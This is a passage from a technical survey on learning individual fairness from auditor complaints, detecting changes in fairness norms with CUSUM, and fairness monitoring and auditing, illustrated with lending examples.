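An adversary may choose who applies, so the guarantee covers data drift in the mix of applicants. It does not cover drift in how their features relate to profit. Nor does it cover norm change, because the measure is fixed before the first round. The norm compares only people in the same round, because Gillen and colleagues wanted the system to be able to improve on choices it made before it had learned anything about the measure. They add that if the norm applied across rounds, no algorithm could keep both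 regret and the number of violations growing more slowly than $T$.

### Auditors who differ or are replaced

This regulator must judge every pair of applicants without error by one unchanging formula, and 1,000 applicants form 499,500 pairs. *Metric-Free Individual Fairness in Online Learning* (Bechavod, Jung and Wu, 2022) requires much less. Its auditor names a single pair per round, and only if some pair's gap exceeds the auditor's distance for that pair by more than a set tolerance. The distances need not follow any formula and may change every round.

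Their system never estimates a distance. It turns each complaint into invented training examples:

1. It adds $C$ copies of the person with the better chance, marked as people it should have refused.
2. It adds $C$ copies of the other person, marked as people it should have approved.
3. It passes these, along with the real outcomes, to an ordinary learning algorithm.

A learner that tries to fit the invented examples will bring the two people's chances closer together. With Hedge, the weighting method from the last section, and $N$ candidate rules, regret and the number of rounds with a violation are both at most

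$$(C+k)\sqrt{T \ln N}, \qquad C \ge \frac{k+1}{\varepsilon},$$

where $\varepsilon$ is how much stricter the comparator's tolerance is than the auditor's. For ten applicants per round, 1,000 rules and an $\varepsilon$ of 0.05, the bound only drops below the number of rounds after about 365,000 rounds.

The bound on violations also assumes that in rounds without a complaint, the system makes at least as many errors as the best rule that is always fair. Bechavod and colleagues made this assumption in their corrected version, after finding an error in their original 2020 proof.

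This can fail in a simple case. Each round brings one applicant who would repay and one who would default, and the auditor objects if their chances of approval differ by more than 0.2. The system mixes an accurate rule, which approves only the repayer, with an equal rule, which refuses both. With an $\varepsilon$ of 0.1, $C$ is 30. Each round without a complaint favours the accurate rule by 1, and each complaint favours the equal rule by 29. The gap in approval chances therefore grows until the auditor complains, shrinks, and then grows again. The system breaks the norm about once every 30 rounds indefinitely, so violations grow in proportion to $T$ rather than $\sqrt{T}$. In rounds without a complaint, the gap is close to 0.2, which makes the system more accurate than a comparator that has to stay within 0.1.

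*Individually Fair Learning with One-Sided Feedback* (Bechavod and Roth, 2022) replaces the auditor with a panel. An adversary may choose a new panel every round, and its members may disagree with one another. A pair counts as a violation if at least a share $\gamma$ of the panel objects to it, so one objection is enough when $\gamma$ is low enough, and every member must object when $\gamma = 1$.

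Suppose five auditors put the distance between two applicants at 0.05, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, and the operator requires three objections. If we ignore the tolerance, a gap of 0.25 draws three objections and counts as a violation, while a gap of 0.15 draws only two and does not. The limit for this pair is therefore 0.2, the distance given by the third-strictest auditor. The decisive auditor may differ from pair to pair, but every pair has one whose verdict matches the panel's. Bechavod and Roth use this fact to extend the proof for one auditor to a panel.

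They also drop the assumption that the lender learns what refused applicants would have done. Their method counts every refusal as half an error, so approving someone who would repay still looks better than refusing them, and approving someone who would default still looks worse. Letting $C$ grow with the length of the run, as $T^{1/5}$, removes the need for the extra assumption about accuracy. In the two-applicant example, the system would then break the norm about once every $T^{1/5}$ rounds, or $T^{4/5}$ times in all, which is the rate in their theorem. A version that runs efficiently with many candidate rules has a weaker bound of about $T^{41/45}$. *Monotone Individual Fairness* (Bechavod, 2024) improves on this and allows more ways to combine the auditors' views.

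| | Who objects | Regret | Violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gillen and colleagues | One regulator with a fixed measure, who flags every unfair pair | $\sqrt{T}$ | $\log T$ |
| Bechavod and colleagues | One auditor, whose measure may change, who flags one pair | $\sqrt{T}$ | $\sqrt{T}$, under the extra assumption |
| Bechavod and Roth | A panel, possibly new each round, which flags one pair | $T^{4/5}$ | $T^{4/5}$ |
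| Bechavod | Any number of auditors | $T^{2/3}$ | $T^{5/6}$ |

Bechavod and colleagues remark that all their results still hold if the measure changes every round. This guarantee is limited when norms change, because their comparator is a single rule that must satisfy every round's auditor under that auditor's measure. Bechavod and Roth's comparator must likewise satisfy every panel about the applicants that panel saw. At least one such rule always exists, because treating everyone alike satisfies any auditor, but it may perform poorly.

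A system could therefore keep to one compromise throughout and have no regret, as with the fixed comparators in the last section. If the auditor in the two-applicant example accepted any gap for 500 rounds and then accepted no gap, that compromise would make 1,000 errors, twice as many as following each norm in turn would.

### What a fixed rule costs

Even a norm that never changes and that everyone can read has a price. In *Optimal Learning in Fairness-Aware Contextual Bandits* (Xue, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the system knows the similarity measure from the start and chooses between two actions for each person. If $p(x)$ is the chance of approval for someone with features $x$, the norm requires

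$$|p(x) - p(x')| \le L\,\lVert x - x' \rVert$$

for every possible pair of applicants, whether or not they arrive in the same round.

A lender that cared only about profit would approve everyone above some cut-off and nobody below it. The norm forbids such a jump. Suppose credit scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and a loan to someone with score $x$ earns $x - 0.5$. Approving everyone above 0.5 earns 0.125 per applicant. With $L = 5$, the most profitable fair policy raises the chance of approval steadily from 0 at a score of 0.4 to 1 at a score of 0.6. An applicant with a score of 0.45 then has a one in four chance of getting a loan that will lose money, and one with a score of 0.55 has a one in four chance of being refused a loan that would have made money. Following the norm lowers profit by $1/(24L^2)$ per applicant, which is about 1.3% of the profit for $L = 5$ and a third of it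 for $L = 1$.

The lender pays this for as long as the norm applies. Regret includes none of it, because the comparator must also be fair.

The norm also makes learning slower. Xue and colleagues' algorithms comply in every round, and their regret is of the order of

$$\sqrt{T} + T^{(n-2)/(n-1)}$$

up to logarithmic factors, where the second term applies only with four or more features. Over a million rounds, ignoring constants, that is 1,000 for three features, 11,000 for four and about 216,000 for ten. With one feature, the cut-off is a single point. With more, it is a surface, and the best chance of approval can vary along it, depending on how many applicants lie on either side. The system has to learn that whole pattern and not just a few weights. Xue and colleagues prove that no algorithm can do better in the worst case when distance is the sum of the differences between features. Gillen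 and colleagues avoid this cost because their norm compares only people in the same round.

Xue and colleagues assume a fixed norm and a fixed population, so their results cover neither norm change nor data drift.

### Starting again when the norm changes

Gillen and colleagues' guarantee does extend to a changing norm if the system knows when the changes happen. Suppose the measure changes $S$ times. The changes divide the run into $S+1$ periods, and within each period the measure is fixed. If the system forgets everything at each change and starts again, the original theorem applies to every period separately. Let $B$ be the bound on violations in one period. It doesn't depend on how long the period lasts, so the bound for the whole run is

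$$(S+1)\,B,$$

whether the changes are close together or far apart.

Regret suffers less. If the periods last $T_0, \dots, T_S$ rounds, the $\sqrt{T}$ term becomes a sum of square roots, and

$$\sum_{j=0}^{S} \sqrt{T_j} \le \sqrt{(S+1)\,T}.$$

Three changes quadruple the bound on violations but only double this part of the regret. The system can avoid the doubling by discarding its distance estimates and keeping its reward estimates, because a change of norm doesn't alter the reward for each decision. The $\sqrt{T}$ term then stays the same, and only the logarithmic term grows by a factor of $S+1$. Separating facts from norms in this way also allowed E4 to switch welfare functions without new data.

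If the system doesn't know when the norm changes, the argument fails, because binary search assumes that the true measure is still in the remaining set. In the earlier example, the system had narrowed the distance to between 0.398 and 0.406. Suppose the regulator becomes stricter and the distance falls to 0.2. The system tries 0.402 and draws a complaint, so it lowers its upper limit to 0.402. It then tries 0.400 and draws another complaint. Its guesses approach 0.398 but never go below it, so the regulator objects in every later round and the number of violations grows in proportion to $T$.

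Each of these complaints alone is also compatible with the old norm, because the system never tries a gap it knows the regulator used to accept. It would do better to settle on a gap of 0.398 once the range is narrow enough. That gap draws no complaints under the old norm, so if the regulator never makes mistakes, the next complaint would show that the norm had changed.

An operator could also restart on a schedule, say every $w$ rounds. There are then about $T/w$ periods with up to $B$ violations each, and each change can spoil at most the rest of the period in which it falls. The total is at most about

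$$\frac{BT}{w} + Sw,$$

which is smallest at $w = \sqrt{BT/S}$, where it equals $2\sqrt{BST}$. In the example, $B$ is at most 7, since seven guesses are enough. For one change in 1,000 rounds, the best schedule restarts every 84 rounds and allows up to 167 violations, compared with 14 if the system knew the date of the change. Not knowing the date turns a bound that barely grows with $T$ into one that grows with its square root.

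### Stricter norms bring complaints and looser ones bring silence

Now suppose the regulator relaxes the requirement instead, and the distance rises from 0.4 to 0.8. The system tries 0.402 and gets no complaint, so it raises its lower limit. It tries 0.404 and again gets no complaint. It moves up towards 0.406 and stays there, and nobody complains because it is treating the two applicants more alike than anyone now requires.

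The loss can be large. Suppose the system picks one of the two applicants each round, earning 1 for the first and nothing for the second. With a permitted gap of $d$, it earns the most by picking the first with probability $(1+d)/2$. Under the new norm, that would earn 0.90 per round, but the system still earns 0.70. Over 1,000 rounds it loses about 200, with zero constraint violation.

When a system tries a gap, a complaint means that the regulator's limit is below that gap, and silence means that the limit is at least that high. Silence doesn't show whether the regulator would accept a larger gap, so the system can discover that the norm has loosened only by trying something the old norm forbade. If it tries a gap of 0.5 once every 50 rounds, it will notice a loosening within 50 rounds and lose at most 10 in earnings. But if the norm has not changed, those trials cause 20 violations per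 1,000 rounds, which treat real applicants unfairly.

An operator could check whether the norm has loosened by asking the regulator about decisions without carrying them out. Gillen and colleagues' regulator judges the probabilities rather than the eventual choice, so the operator could submit proposed probabilities for comment. This takes up the regulator's time but harms no applicant. Restarting the search on a schedule would also detect a looser norm, since each new search begins with a gap of 0.5 and increases it if nobody objects.

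The system built by Bechavod and colleagues already tests the limit, because it keeps drifting towards accuracy until someone complains. If the auditor in the two-applicant example stopped objecting, the gap would grow from 0.2 to 0.8 in about 105 rounds, with Hedge set up for a run of 1,000. The system also adapts to a stricter norm, but more slowly, because the accurate rule built up a lead while the norm was permissive. After 500 rounds in which the auditor accepted anything, it would take about 20 complaints in a row to bring the gap back to 0.2. The system can therefore follow the norm in both directions, although no theorem guarantees it. Because it keeps testing the limit, it also breaks a fixed norm every 30 rounds.

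The US lending rule of 2026 was a loosening of this kind, since it removed a ground for complaint. A lender that learned about fairness only from complaints would have had no reason to change anything. A public announcement is therefore more useful to such a system when a norm loosens than when it tightens, because complaints will eventually reveal a tightening.

### Choosing between incompatible criteria

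The systems described so far learn the details of one kind of norm, individual fairness. Awasthi, Cortes and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Individual and Group Fairness*, use complaints to choose which kind of norm to satisfy. They reject a "static definition" of fairness in favour of a "dynamic definition" that depends on how users react to the system.

One example is COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. Among defendants who did not reoffend, it had wrongly predicted reoffending twice as often for Black people as for white people. The company that developed it replied that the tool was fair by other natural measures. Later research showed that a tool often cannot satisfy all such measures at once.

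In the model, each criterion is a point in a graph, and a line joins any two criteria that a system cannot satisfy together. A criterion is either fixed, meaning that the system currently satisfies it, or unfixed. Each round proceeds as follows:

1. The system may fix one criterion $i$ at a cost $c_i$, which covers such things as staff time, new data or lost accuracy. This unfixes every criterion joined to $i$. The system may also do nothing.
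2. Complaints arrive. Someone, or a trained classifier, assigns them to criteria.
3. The system incurs a loss between 0 and $B$ for each criterion that the complaints concern.

The aim is to keep the total of fixing costs and complaint losses low.

**Random complaints.** In the stochastic setting, the average loss from complaints depends only on which criteria are currently fixed. With $k$ criteria there can be up to $2^k$ configurations, too many to try. Awasthi and colleagues assume that complaints about one criterion depend on only a few others, so that trying a small number $r$ of configurations is enough to predict the losses in the rest. Their simplest algorithm spends $N$ rounds in each of the $r$ configurations, calculates which configuration is best overall, and stays there. The trial rounds add about $rN$ to the regret. The estimates are off by about $1/\sqrt{N}$, which can increase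 the regret by up to about $T/\sqrt{N}$ over the remaining rounds. Choosing $N$ to balance the two gives regret of the order of $r^{1/3}T^{2/3}$. A more elaborate algorithm reconsiders its choice from time to time and reduces the regret to about $\sqrt{T}$ if each criterion interacts with few others. Both algorithms need a solver to find the best configuration, which is computationally hard in general.

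The comparator in this setting moves to the best configuration and remains there "forever", as Awasthi and colleagues put it. The definition is dynamic only in the sense that users' reactions select it, and it is static once the system has learned the pattern of complaints. The guarantees do not cover changes in norms or data drift, since either would alter that pattern. The experiments, which used simulated complaints about 50 or 100 criteria, also kept the pattern fixed.

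**Arbitrary complaints.** The adversarial setting allows any sequence of complaints, and its comparator is given the whole sequence in advance and can switch at any time. In this setting, a fixed criterion causes no loss. If every fixing cost is at least 1, the algorithm's total loss is at most $2B+4$ times the comparator's. This covers norm change, as long as the change shows up in complaints about criteria already in the graph.

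With a single criterion, the algorithm waits until the total loss from complaints equals the loss from fixing the criterion, and then fixes it. Its total loss is never more than about twice the minimum. This policy can perform badly when criteria conflict. Suppose fixing one criterion incurs a loss of 100, fixing an incompatible one incurs a loss of 1, and each complaint incurs a loss of 1. Complaints arrive in a repeating pattern of 100 about the first criterion, then one about the second. After 50 repetitions, a system following this policy has lost 10,100, because it repeatedly undoes its fix to the first criterion. If it had fixed the first criterion once and tolerated the complaints about the second, it would have lost 150.

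The algorithm by Awasthi and colleagues therefore protects each criterion it fixes with a barrier equal to the fixing cost, $c_i$. It undoes the fix only after complaints about incompatible criteria have used up this barrier, and complaints about several such criteria count together.

Suppose two criteria are incompatible, and fixing either one adds 5 to the loss. People complain only about the first for 500 rounds, then only about the second for the next 500. The complaints add 0.3 to the loss in each round that the criterion they concern is unfixed. The table shows the losses.

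| | Total loss |
|---|---|
| Fix the first criterion and never switch | 155 |
| Fix each criterion as soon as people care about it | 10 |
| Wait for complaints, with a barrier | About 20 |

The algorithm takes 17 rounds to respond each time. With $B = 1$, its guarantee is a factor of 6, or 60 in this case, so it did much better than guaranteed.

The adversarial guarantee also has gaps. The model counts no ongoing loss for keeping a criterion that nobody cares about any more, because $c_i$ is counted only once. It also omits the loss from being needlessly strict, which was 200 in the regulator example. Finally, the list of criteria is fixed in advance. Awasthi and colleagues start from the observation that deployed systems draw complaints from user groups that their designers never considered, but the graph can't represent a complaint from such a group until someone adds a place for it.

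Later versions of the model do not make the definition of fairness more dynamic. In *A Theory of Learning with Competing Objectives and User Feedback*, Awasthi, Cortes and colleagues (2024) present it as a general method for balancing objectives, with recommendation systems as the main example. The best policy in the stochastic setting still stays in one configuration permanently. They do separate feedback from data more clearly than before. They write that in the COMPAS case the data stayed the same and complaints alerted the designers to a shortcoming. But they treat the shortcoming as one that had always been there, and the model cannot represent people changing their minds. *Beyond Binary* (2026), which credits the model to 2024 and 2026 papers by the same four researchers, extends it to criteria that a system can satisfy by degrees, with a cost for each adjustment.

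The 2024 paper is also more cautious about complaints. It warns of a "loudest voice effect" if the losses are badly chosen, and it lets a classifier or a human reviewer leave a complaint unassigned, partly to protect against coordinated campaigns. A reviewer can use this power to keep a campaign from being mistaken for a change in norms, but could also prevent a real change from reaching the system.

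## How can a change of norm be told from noise in the data?

A system that restarts its search when the norm changes must detect when the change happened. One unexpected complaint is enough if it comes from a regulator who never makes mistakes, but customers complain for many reasons. Suppose a bank makes 1,000 decisions a month and 2% of them draw a complaint. That is 20 complaints a month on average, and chance alone typically moves the number up or down by four or five. A month with 27 complaints may be the start of a change or may be due to chance.

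### A running score

Statisticians call this problem sequential change detection. A standard solution is the CUSUM procedure (short for "cumulative sum"), which Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021) explain in *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection*. The bank first chooses the rise it wants to detect, say from 2% to 3%. After each decision, it adds to a running score the logarithm of how many times likelier the result is at the new rate than at the old one:

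$$\ell(\text{complaint}) = \ln\frac{0.03}{0.02} \approx 0.405, \qquad \ell(\text{no complaint}) = \ln\frac{0.97}{0.98} \approx -0.010.$$

Whenever the score would fall below zero, the bank resets it to zero, so after decision $n$ it is

$$W_n = \max\big(0,\; W_{n-1} + \ell(X_n)\big).$$

The bank raises an alarm when the score reaches a threshold $b$.

A month with 20 complaints lowers the score by about 1.9, but never below zero. A month with 30 raises it by about 2.2. The score therefore keeps returning to zero at the old rate and climbs at the new one. Without the reset, years of ordinary months would leave the score so far below zero that it would take years to recover.

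The last time the score was zero is also the best estimate of when the change began, so a system that restarts after an alarm can discard complaints from before then.

A low threshold detects changes sooner but raises more false alarms. In an example by Xie and colleagues, the average of a noisy signal rises by a tenth of its standard deviation after 500 observations, too little to see on a graph. With a threshold of 2, CUSUM detects the rise 60 observations later. With a threshold of 1, it would have detected the rise sooner, but only after a false alarm at observation 112. The trade-off favours a higher threshold because, as *Sequential change-point detection* (2022) explains, the average time to a false alarm grows exponentially with the threshold, while the detection delay grows only in proportion to it.

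### How long detection takes

After the change, the average gain in the score per observation is the *Kullback-Leibler divergence* between the new distribution $f_1$ and the old one $f_0$:

$$D(f_1 \,\|\, f_0) = \sum_x f_1(x)\,\ln\frac{f_1(x)}{f_0(x)}.$$

It is zero if the two distributions are the same and grows as they become easier to tell apart. For a complaint rate that goes from $p_0$ to $p_1$, it equals

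$$p_1 \ln\frac{p_1}{p_0} + (1-p_1)\ln\frac{1-p_1}{1-p_0}.$$

If the bank will accept one false alarm per $\gamma$ decisions on average, a threshold of $\ln\gamma$ is always high enough. The score gains about $D$ per decision, so the delay is roughly

$$\frac{\ln \gamma}{D(f_1 \,\|\, f_0)}.$$

*Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) also explains the formula as the evidence required divided by the evidence each observation supplies. As false alarms become rarer, the fraction by which any method could improve on this result shrinks toward zero.

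With one false alarm per 100,000 decisions, or about one every eight years at this bank, the threshold is 11.5.

| Rise in complaint rate | Divergence | Delay in decisions | Delay at 1,000 a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% to 2.5% | 0.0006 | 19,500 | 19 months |
| 2% to 3% | 0.0022 | 5,200 | 5 months |
| 2% to 6% | 0.0267 | 430 | About two weeks |

A rise of half a point takes nearly four times as long to detect as a rise of one point. Making false alarms ten times rarer adds much less delay. For the rise to 3%, it adds about 1,040 decisions, or one month.

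These figures are cautious because the formula is a first approximation that overstates the delay when each decision provides so little evidence. Under a more exact approximation, a threshold of 11.5 would give this bank one false alarm in more than 50 million decisions. A threshold of about 5.2 would give one in 100,000 and detect the rise to 3% in about two months instead of five. Even a crude rule, such as raising an alarm in any month with 32 or more complaints, would give a false alarm less than once in 100 months and detect the rise in under three months on average. An operator should therefore set the threshold by simulation and use the formula to see what the delay depends on.

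A norm can loosen as well as tighten, so the bank needs a second score to detect a fall. By the same formula, a fall from 2% to 1% would take about 3,700 decisions to detect.

### Gradual changes and unknown rates

CUSUM assumes an abrupt change from one known rate to another. Suppose instead that the complaint rate rises steadily from 2% to 3% over ten months. A score set up to detect a change from 2% to 3% goes up on average only once the rate has passed about 2.5%, so it shows almost nothing for the first few months. It reaches 11.5 about a year after the rise began.

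If the operator can specify how a gradual change would unfold, it can include the changing rate in the score. Xie and colleagues report that the delay formula still holds under certain conditions, with $D$ replaced by the long-run average gain per observation. Few operators could predict that precisely how public opinion will change.

When the bank has to guess the new rate, a low guess is safer than a high one. A score set up for 3% still detects a rise to 6%, though it takes about 780 decisions instead of the 430 needed with the right setting. If the bank sets up its score for a rise to 6% and the rate goes to 3%, the score falls on average, and the bank detects the change only by chance.

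Several methods avoid guessing the new rate. The generalised likelihood ratio method considers every possible starting date for the change, finds the rate that best fits the complaints since then, and uses the highest resulting score. This requires much more computation because the bank cannot simply update the last score, so in practice it would look back over a limited window. The bank can instead average over many possible new rates, weighting each one. *Data-Adaptive Symmetric CUSUM for Sequential Change Detection* (2022) estimates the new rate from the latest $w$ observations, which adds about $w$ observations to the delay.

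*Dual Representation of Minimum Divergence Under Integral Constraints* (2026) uses an older construction that requires knowing only the average before the change. The operator starts a new test at every observation and raises an alarm as soon as any test detects that the average has moved. If the probability that a given test ever gives a false alarm is at most $\alpha$, the average time to a false alarm is at least $1/\alpha$ observations.

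### One alarm, three possible causes

All these methods detect that the complaint rate has changed, but they cannot tell why. Suppose the bank refuses applicants with short credit histories, and some of them think this unfair. The complaint rate is then a product of three shares:

$$\underbrace{10\%}_{\text{affected}} \times \underbrace{40\%}_{\text{of those, object}} \times \underbrace{50\%}_{\text{of those, report it}} = 2\%.$$

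The complaint rate rises to 3% if the share who object goes from 40% to 60%, if the share of objectors who report goes from 50% to 75%, or if the share affected goes from 10% to 15%. The complaints, score, delay and alarm look the same in all three cases.

A rise in complaints reflects a norm change only if more of the affected people object. Complaints can also rise because objectors are more likely to report, for example after the bank adds a complaints button to its app. Or more people may be affected, either because more young people are applying, which is data drift, or because the bank has quietly tightened its own rule. An operator that treated every alarm as a norm change would rewrite its definition of fairness even when the new button was the only reason complaints rose.

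The causes can also cancel out. If objection rises to 60% while reporting falls to 33%, the complaint rate stays at 2%, and a detector that uses only complaints will miss the change of norm. An operator could cause the fall in reporting, on purpose or not, by making its complaints form harder to find.

Researchers have studied a closely related problem, in which someone collects reports of harm and wants to know which groups a system harms most. In *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence*, Dai, Gradu and colleagues (2025) compare each group's share of the reports with its share of the population. If a fraction $h$ of the group has suffered the harm, the ratio between the two shares is

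$$F + h\,(T - F),$$

where $T$ and $F$ are the rates at which harmed and unharmed members of the group report, each divided by the average reporting rate of the whole population. Suppose a group makes up 1.5 times as many of the reports as its size would suggest, and $F = 1$. If $T = 2$, half of the group has suffered harm. If $T = 4$, the figure is 17%. The reports alone do not reveal $T$ or $F$, as Dai and colleagues acknowledge, so the operator needs some outside knowledge of who reports.

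They tested the approach on American mortgage data from 2019, with 115 groups defined by race, sex and age. The harm was being refused a loan despite a healthy debt-to-income ratio. The data contain no complaints, so they simulated three reporting patterns. When applicants in good financial health were the most likely to report, one of their tests needed about 4,200 reports to flag a group, and the groups it flagged suffered the harm 82% more often than average. When applicants in poor financial health were the most likely to report, which made the reports misleading, the test needed only about 1,700 reports, and the groups it flagged suffered the harm 71% more often than average.

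Comparing each group's share of complaints has an advantage over counting complaints, because the shares stay the same if a button makes everyone twice as likely to report. For the same reason, the method would miss a norm change that raised objections equally in all groups. It also requires a fixed definition of harm, so a customer who complains about something that was acceptable under the old norm but not the new one would count as a false reporter. The method therefore doesn't cover norm change, and its basic form doesn't cover data drift either.

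### Monitoring how the system treats people

If the bank knows which practice is in dispute, it can use its own records to find the share affected. If the dispute is about a gap between groups, the bank can use a fairness monitor, a program that updates an estimate of the gap after every decision a running system makes.

Henzinger, Karimi and colleagues (2023), in *Runtime Monitoring of Dynamic Fairness Properties*, built one for populations that respond to the decisions. In their main example, the quantity of interest is the difference between two groups' average credit scores. Each repaid loan raises the borrower's score by one point and each default lowers it by one, so the averages move while the monitor is trying to measure them. The monitor deals with this in three steps:

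1. It subtracts from each applicant's score the total shift in the group's average that earlier loans have caused.
2. It averages the results to estimate where the group's average started.
3. It adds the total shift back to get the current average, with an interval for the uncertainty.

It does this separately for each group and takes the difference. With scores from 0 to 10 and 10,000 observed applicants per group, the 95% interval for that difference is about ±0.6 points.

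The monitor requires data on every applicant's score, decision and repayment, but no prior information about how the bank decides or who will repay. It also assumes that the effect of each outcome on the group's average score is known. That assumption would fail if a recession lowered scores for other reasons. The method covers data drift of a known kind under a fixed definition of fairness.

The choice of definition made a large difference in the simulations. A lender that aimed only for profit ended up fairer in the long run, measured by the gap in credit scores, than one that satisfied equal opportunity in each round of decisions. A monitor that tracked only one of these definitions would not have shown how fair the lender was under the other.

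Cano and colleagues point out that, without such assumptions, a monitor can report the average of past outcomes exactly but cannot predict the long-run average, because a coin that has always landed tails may land heads from now on. Even for a coin that never changes, the margin of error needed depends on how often someone checks. After 1,000 tosses, the 95% interval is about ±4 percentage points if it has to be right only at that moment, and about ±9 points if the intervals at all times have to be right together. An operator who checks a dashboard every day and acts on the first bad reading needs the wider interval.

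Cano and colleagues also consider programs that intervene to keep a fairness measure within a target range. The range can differ from step to step, so it could represent a changing norm. But someone has to supply the ranges, and the general method for keeping an average in range requires a value that lies in all of them. This is similar to the requirement that fixed comparators satisfy every norm in the sequence.

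Auditors often want a verdict instead of a running estimate. In *Auditing Fairness by Betting*, Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2023) imagine a sceptic who starts with a stake of 1 and bets against the claim that two groups receive the same average decision. For each pair of applicants, one from each group, the sceptic's wealth is multiplied by

$$1 + \lambda\,(Y_A - Y_B),$$

where $Y_A$ and $Y_B$ are the two decisions and $\lambda$ is the size of the bet. If the system is fair, the wealth does not grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. The auditor can therefore check after every pair and declare the system unfair as soon as the wealth hits 20. For a bank that approves 60% of group A and 40% of group B, the best fixed bet gets there after roughly 76 pairs. The sceptic has to learn the best bet along the way, which takes somewhat longer. The method works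 for demographic parity and equal opportunity, and it allows the population, the system and the way of sampling to change, so it covers data drift. The definition of fairness stays the same.

*Global Sequential Testing for Multi-Stream Auditing* (Bharti, Pal and Sulam, 2026) extends the idea to many groups. With ten groups, the usual test stops only when the wealth in one of them reaches 200. If every group shows a slight problem, multiplying the groups' wealth is quicker, since ten groups with a wealth of 1.35 each give a product of 20. The paper's guarantees assume that each group's data come independently from an unchanging distribution, so they cover neither kind of change.

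A legal tolerance makes the auditor's task harder. In *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access*, Pitsiorlas, Sourla and Kountouris (2026) tested whether fixed income-prediction models kept the gap between men and women within 5 percentage points, using at most 4,000 queries. A gap of 17 points in favourable predictions took about 190 queries to establish. A gap of 9 points took about 2,350, and a quarter of the audits were inconclusive. For equal opportunity, which compares only people with high incomes, a gap of 7.5 points left 80% of the audits inconclusive. The stopping thresholds were practical choices without an exact error guarantee. The study kept the model and the tolerance fixed, but an auditor who saved the answers could apply a new tolerance to them without further queries.

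The newest tools make it easier to change what a monitor measures. *FairMon* (Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2026) displays fairness measures in real time to help people oversee high-stakes systems, as the EU's AI Act requires. Operators describe the fairness property in a specification language that can express the conditional probabilities used in definitions such as equal opportunity. An operator could write a new specification after a norm changes, but would first have to know the new norm.

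### Asking people directly

To isolate the share of people who object, the bank can ask the same panel every six months which of, say, 30 described lending decisions are unfair. The descriptions never change, so the share of people affected cannot influence the answers. The bank asks every panel member, so it also doesn't matter who would have bothered to complain.

A small panel is enough to detect a large change. If 80 of 200 members object to refusals for short credit histories in one survey and 120 do in the next, the share has risen by 20 points. The standard deviation of the difference between two such surveys is about 5 points, and usually less when the same people answer both. The second survey would therefore reveal a change that might take months to show up in complaints. A panel of this size would not reveal a change of two or three points. People also give different answers to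 the same question without having changed their minds, so the bank should repeat some questions after a short interval to measure how much answers vary for this reason.

Fixed panels and fixed cases both go out of date. Members drop out, and those who stay may think harder about fairness because they are repeatedly asked about it. The panel also ages and misses the effect of new generations. The bank can replace a fifth of the members each year and use the other four fifths to measure changes of mind. The problem is worse for the cases, because if none of them mentions single parents, the bank cannot learn from the panel that people have come to think single parents deserve protection. The bank needs to keep the old cases and add new ones, and complaints are a good source of ideas.

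To check whether a larger share of the people who object are now complaining, the bank can record how each complaint arrived. Suppose it normally gets 12 complaints a month by phone and 8 by letter. If 50% more people object, both figures should rise by 50%, to 18 and 12. If the ten extra complaints all come through a new web form, easier reporting is the likelier explanation. The comparison is less clear when people who would have phoned use the form instead, and it fails when publicity makes people more willing to complain by every route.

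A more reliable method is to ask a random sample of affected applicants whether they thought the decision unfair and whether they complained. In a sample of 400, the original shares would give 160 objectors, 80 of whom complained. A later sample with 240 objectors and 120 complaints would show that more applicants think the decision unfair, while one with 160 objectors and 120 complaints would show only that objectors have become more likely to complain.

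| Cause of the rise to 3% | Affected, from bank records | Panel members who object | Objectors who complained |
|---|---|---|---|
| More people object | 10% | 60% | 50% |
| More objectors report | 10% | 40% | 75% |
| More people affected | 15% | 40% | 50% |

Survey results can also shift when some groups become more likely to answer than others. Suppose half of the affected applicants are young and half are old, and that 60% of the young and 20% of the old object, or 40% overall. If both groups answer at the same rate, the survey result is 40%. If the young later become three times as likely to answer as the old, the result rises to 50%, although nobody has changed their mind. The bank can correct this by reweighting the answers in inverse proportion to each age group's response rate, which brings the figure back to 40%. It can also hold the weights at the original mix of ages, so that an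 influx of young applicants does not look like a change of opinion.

Reweighting corrects only for characteristics the bank has recorded. If objectors of every age are twice as likely to answer as other people, a true share of 40% objecting appears as 57%, and weighting by age will not remove the error. The bank can still see a trend if this difference in response rates stays constant, but a controversy that suddenly made objectors more likely to answer would produce a false trend.

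### Coordinated complaints

CUSUM treats every complaint as independent evidence. With the score at zero and a threshold of 11.5, 29 complaints in a row raise an alarm, and one organiser with a mailing list could generate that many in an afternoon. A slower campaign of ten extra complaints a month would look exactly like a rise from 2% to 3% in the complaint rate. Comparing groups does not solve this problem. If a group makes up 5% of applicants and normally files 5 of every 100 complaints, ten more from its members raise its share of complaints to almost 14%, nearly three times its share of applicants.

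To reduce the risk of mistaking a campaign for a general change of norm, the bank can accept only complaints that refer to an actual decision and count near-identical letters as one. However, the first rule excludes people whom the bank discouraged from applying, because they have no decision to refer to. The second may undercount sincere complaints from people who copy a template because they find it hard to write their own.

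Coordination also doesn't prove that a complaint is unrepresentative. A lawsuit by a consumer organisation ended different insurance prices for men and women in the EU. A campaign mainly changes the reporting share, so the bank still has to find out how many people agree with it. The bank can ask a randomly chosen panel, because organisers cannot choose who sits on it. If they persuade some of its members, opinion really has changed.

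This suggests using complaints to decide when to survey the panel, and the panel's answers to decide whether the norm has changed. A false alarm then leads to an unnecessary survey rather than a mistaken change to the lending rule, so the bank can use a lower threshold. If it accepts one false alarm per 10,000 decisions, or about one every ten months, the formula gives a delay of 4,200 decisions in detecting a rise to 3%, a month less than before.

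## Do people's judgments of fairness change or only waver?

A panel survey can show that opinion has moved only if people who have not changed their minds keep giving the same answers, and often they don't. *Response instability* is how often a person answers the same question differently at different times. Some of the most detailed measurements concern who should receive a donated kidney.

### Asking about the same patients again

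Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, showed people pairs of hypothetical patients and asked which one should get the only available kidney. Eight facts described each patient, including their number of dependent children, their years on the waiting list, the years of life they would gain, their past violent crimes and how much they drank before diagnosis. Each session had 60 pairs and took about 22 minutes. Six of the pairs came up twice in every session, with the order of the patients and facts shuffled to make them harder to recognise. People completed up to five sessions, about 45 hours apart on average. The results cover the 404 of 1,410 participants who gave valid answers in at least three sessions.

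The descriptions of the repeated patients never changed, so data drift cannot explain a different answer.

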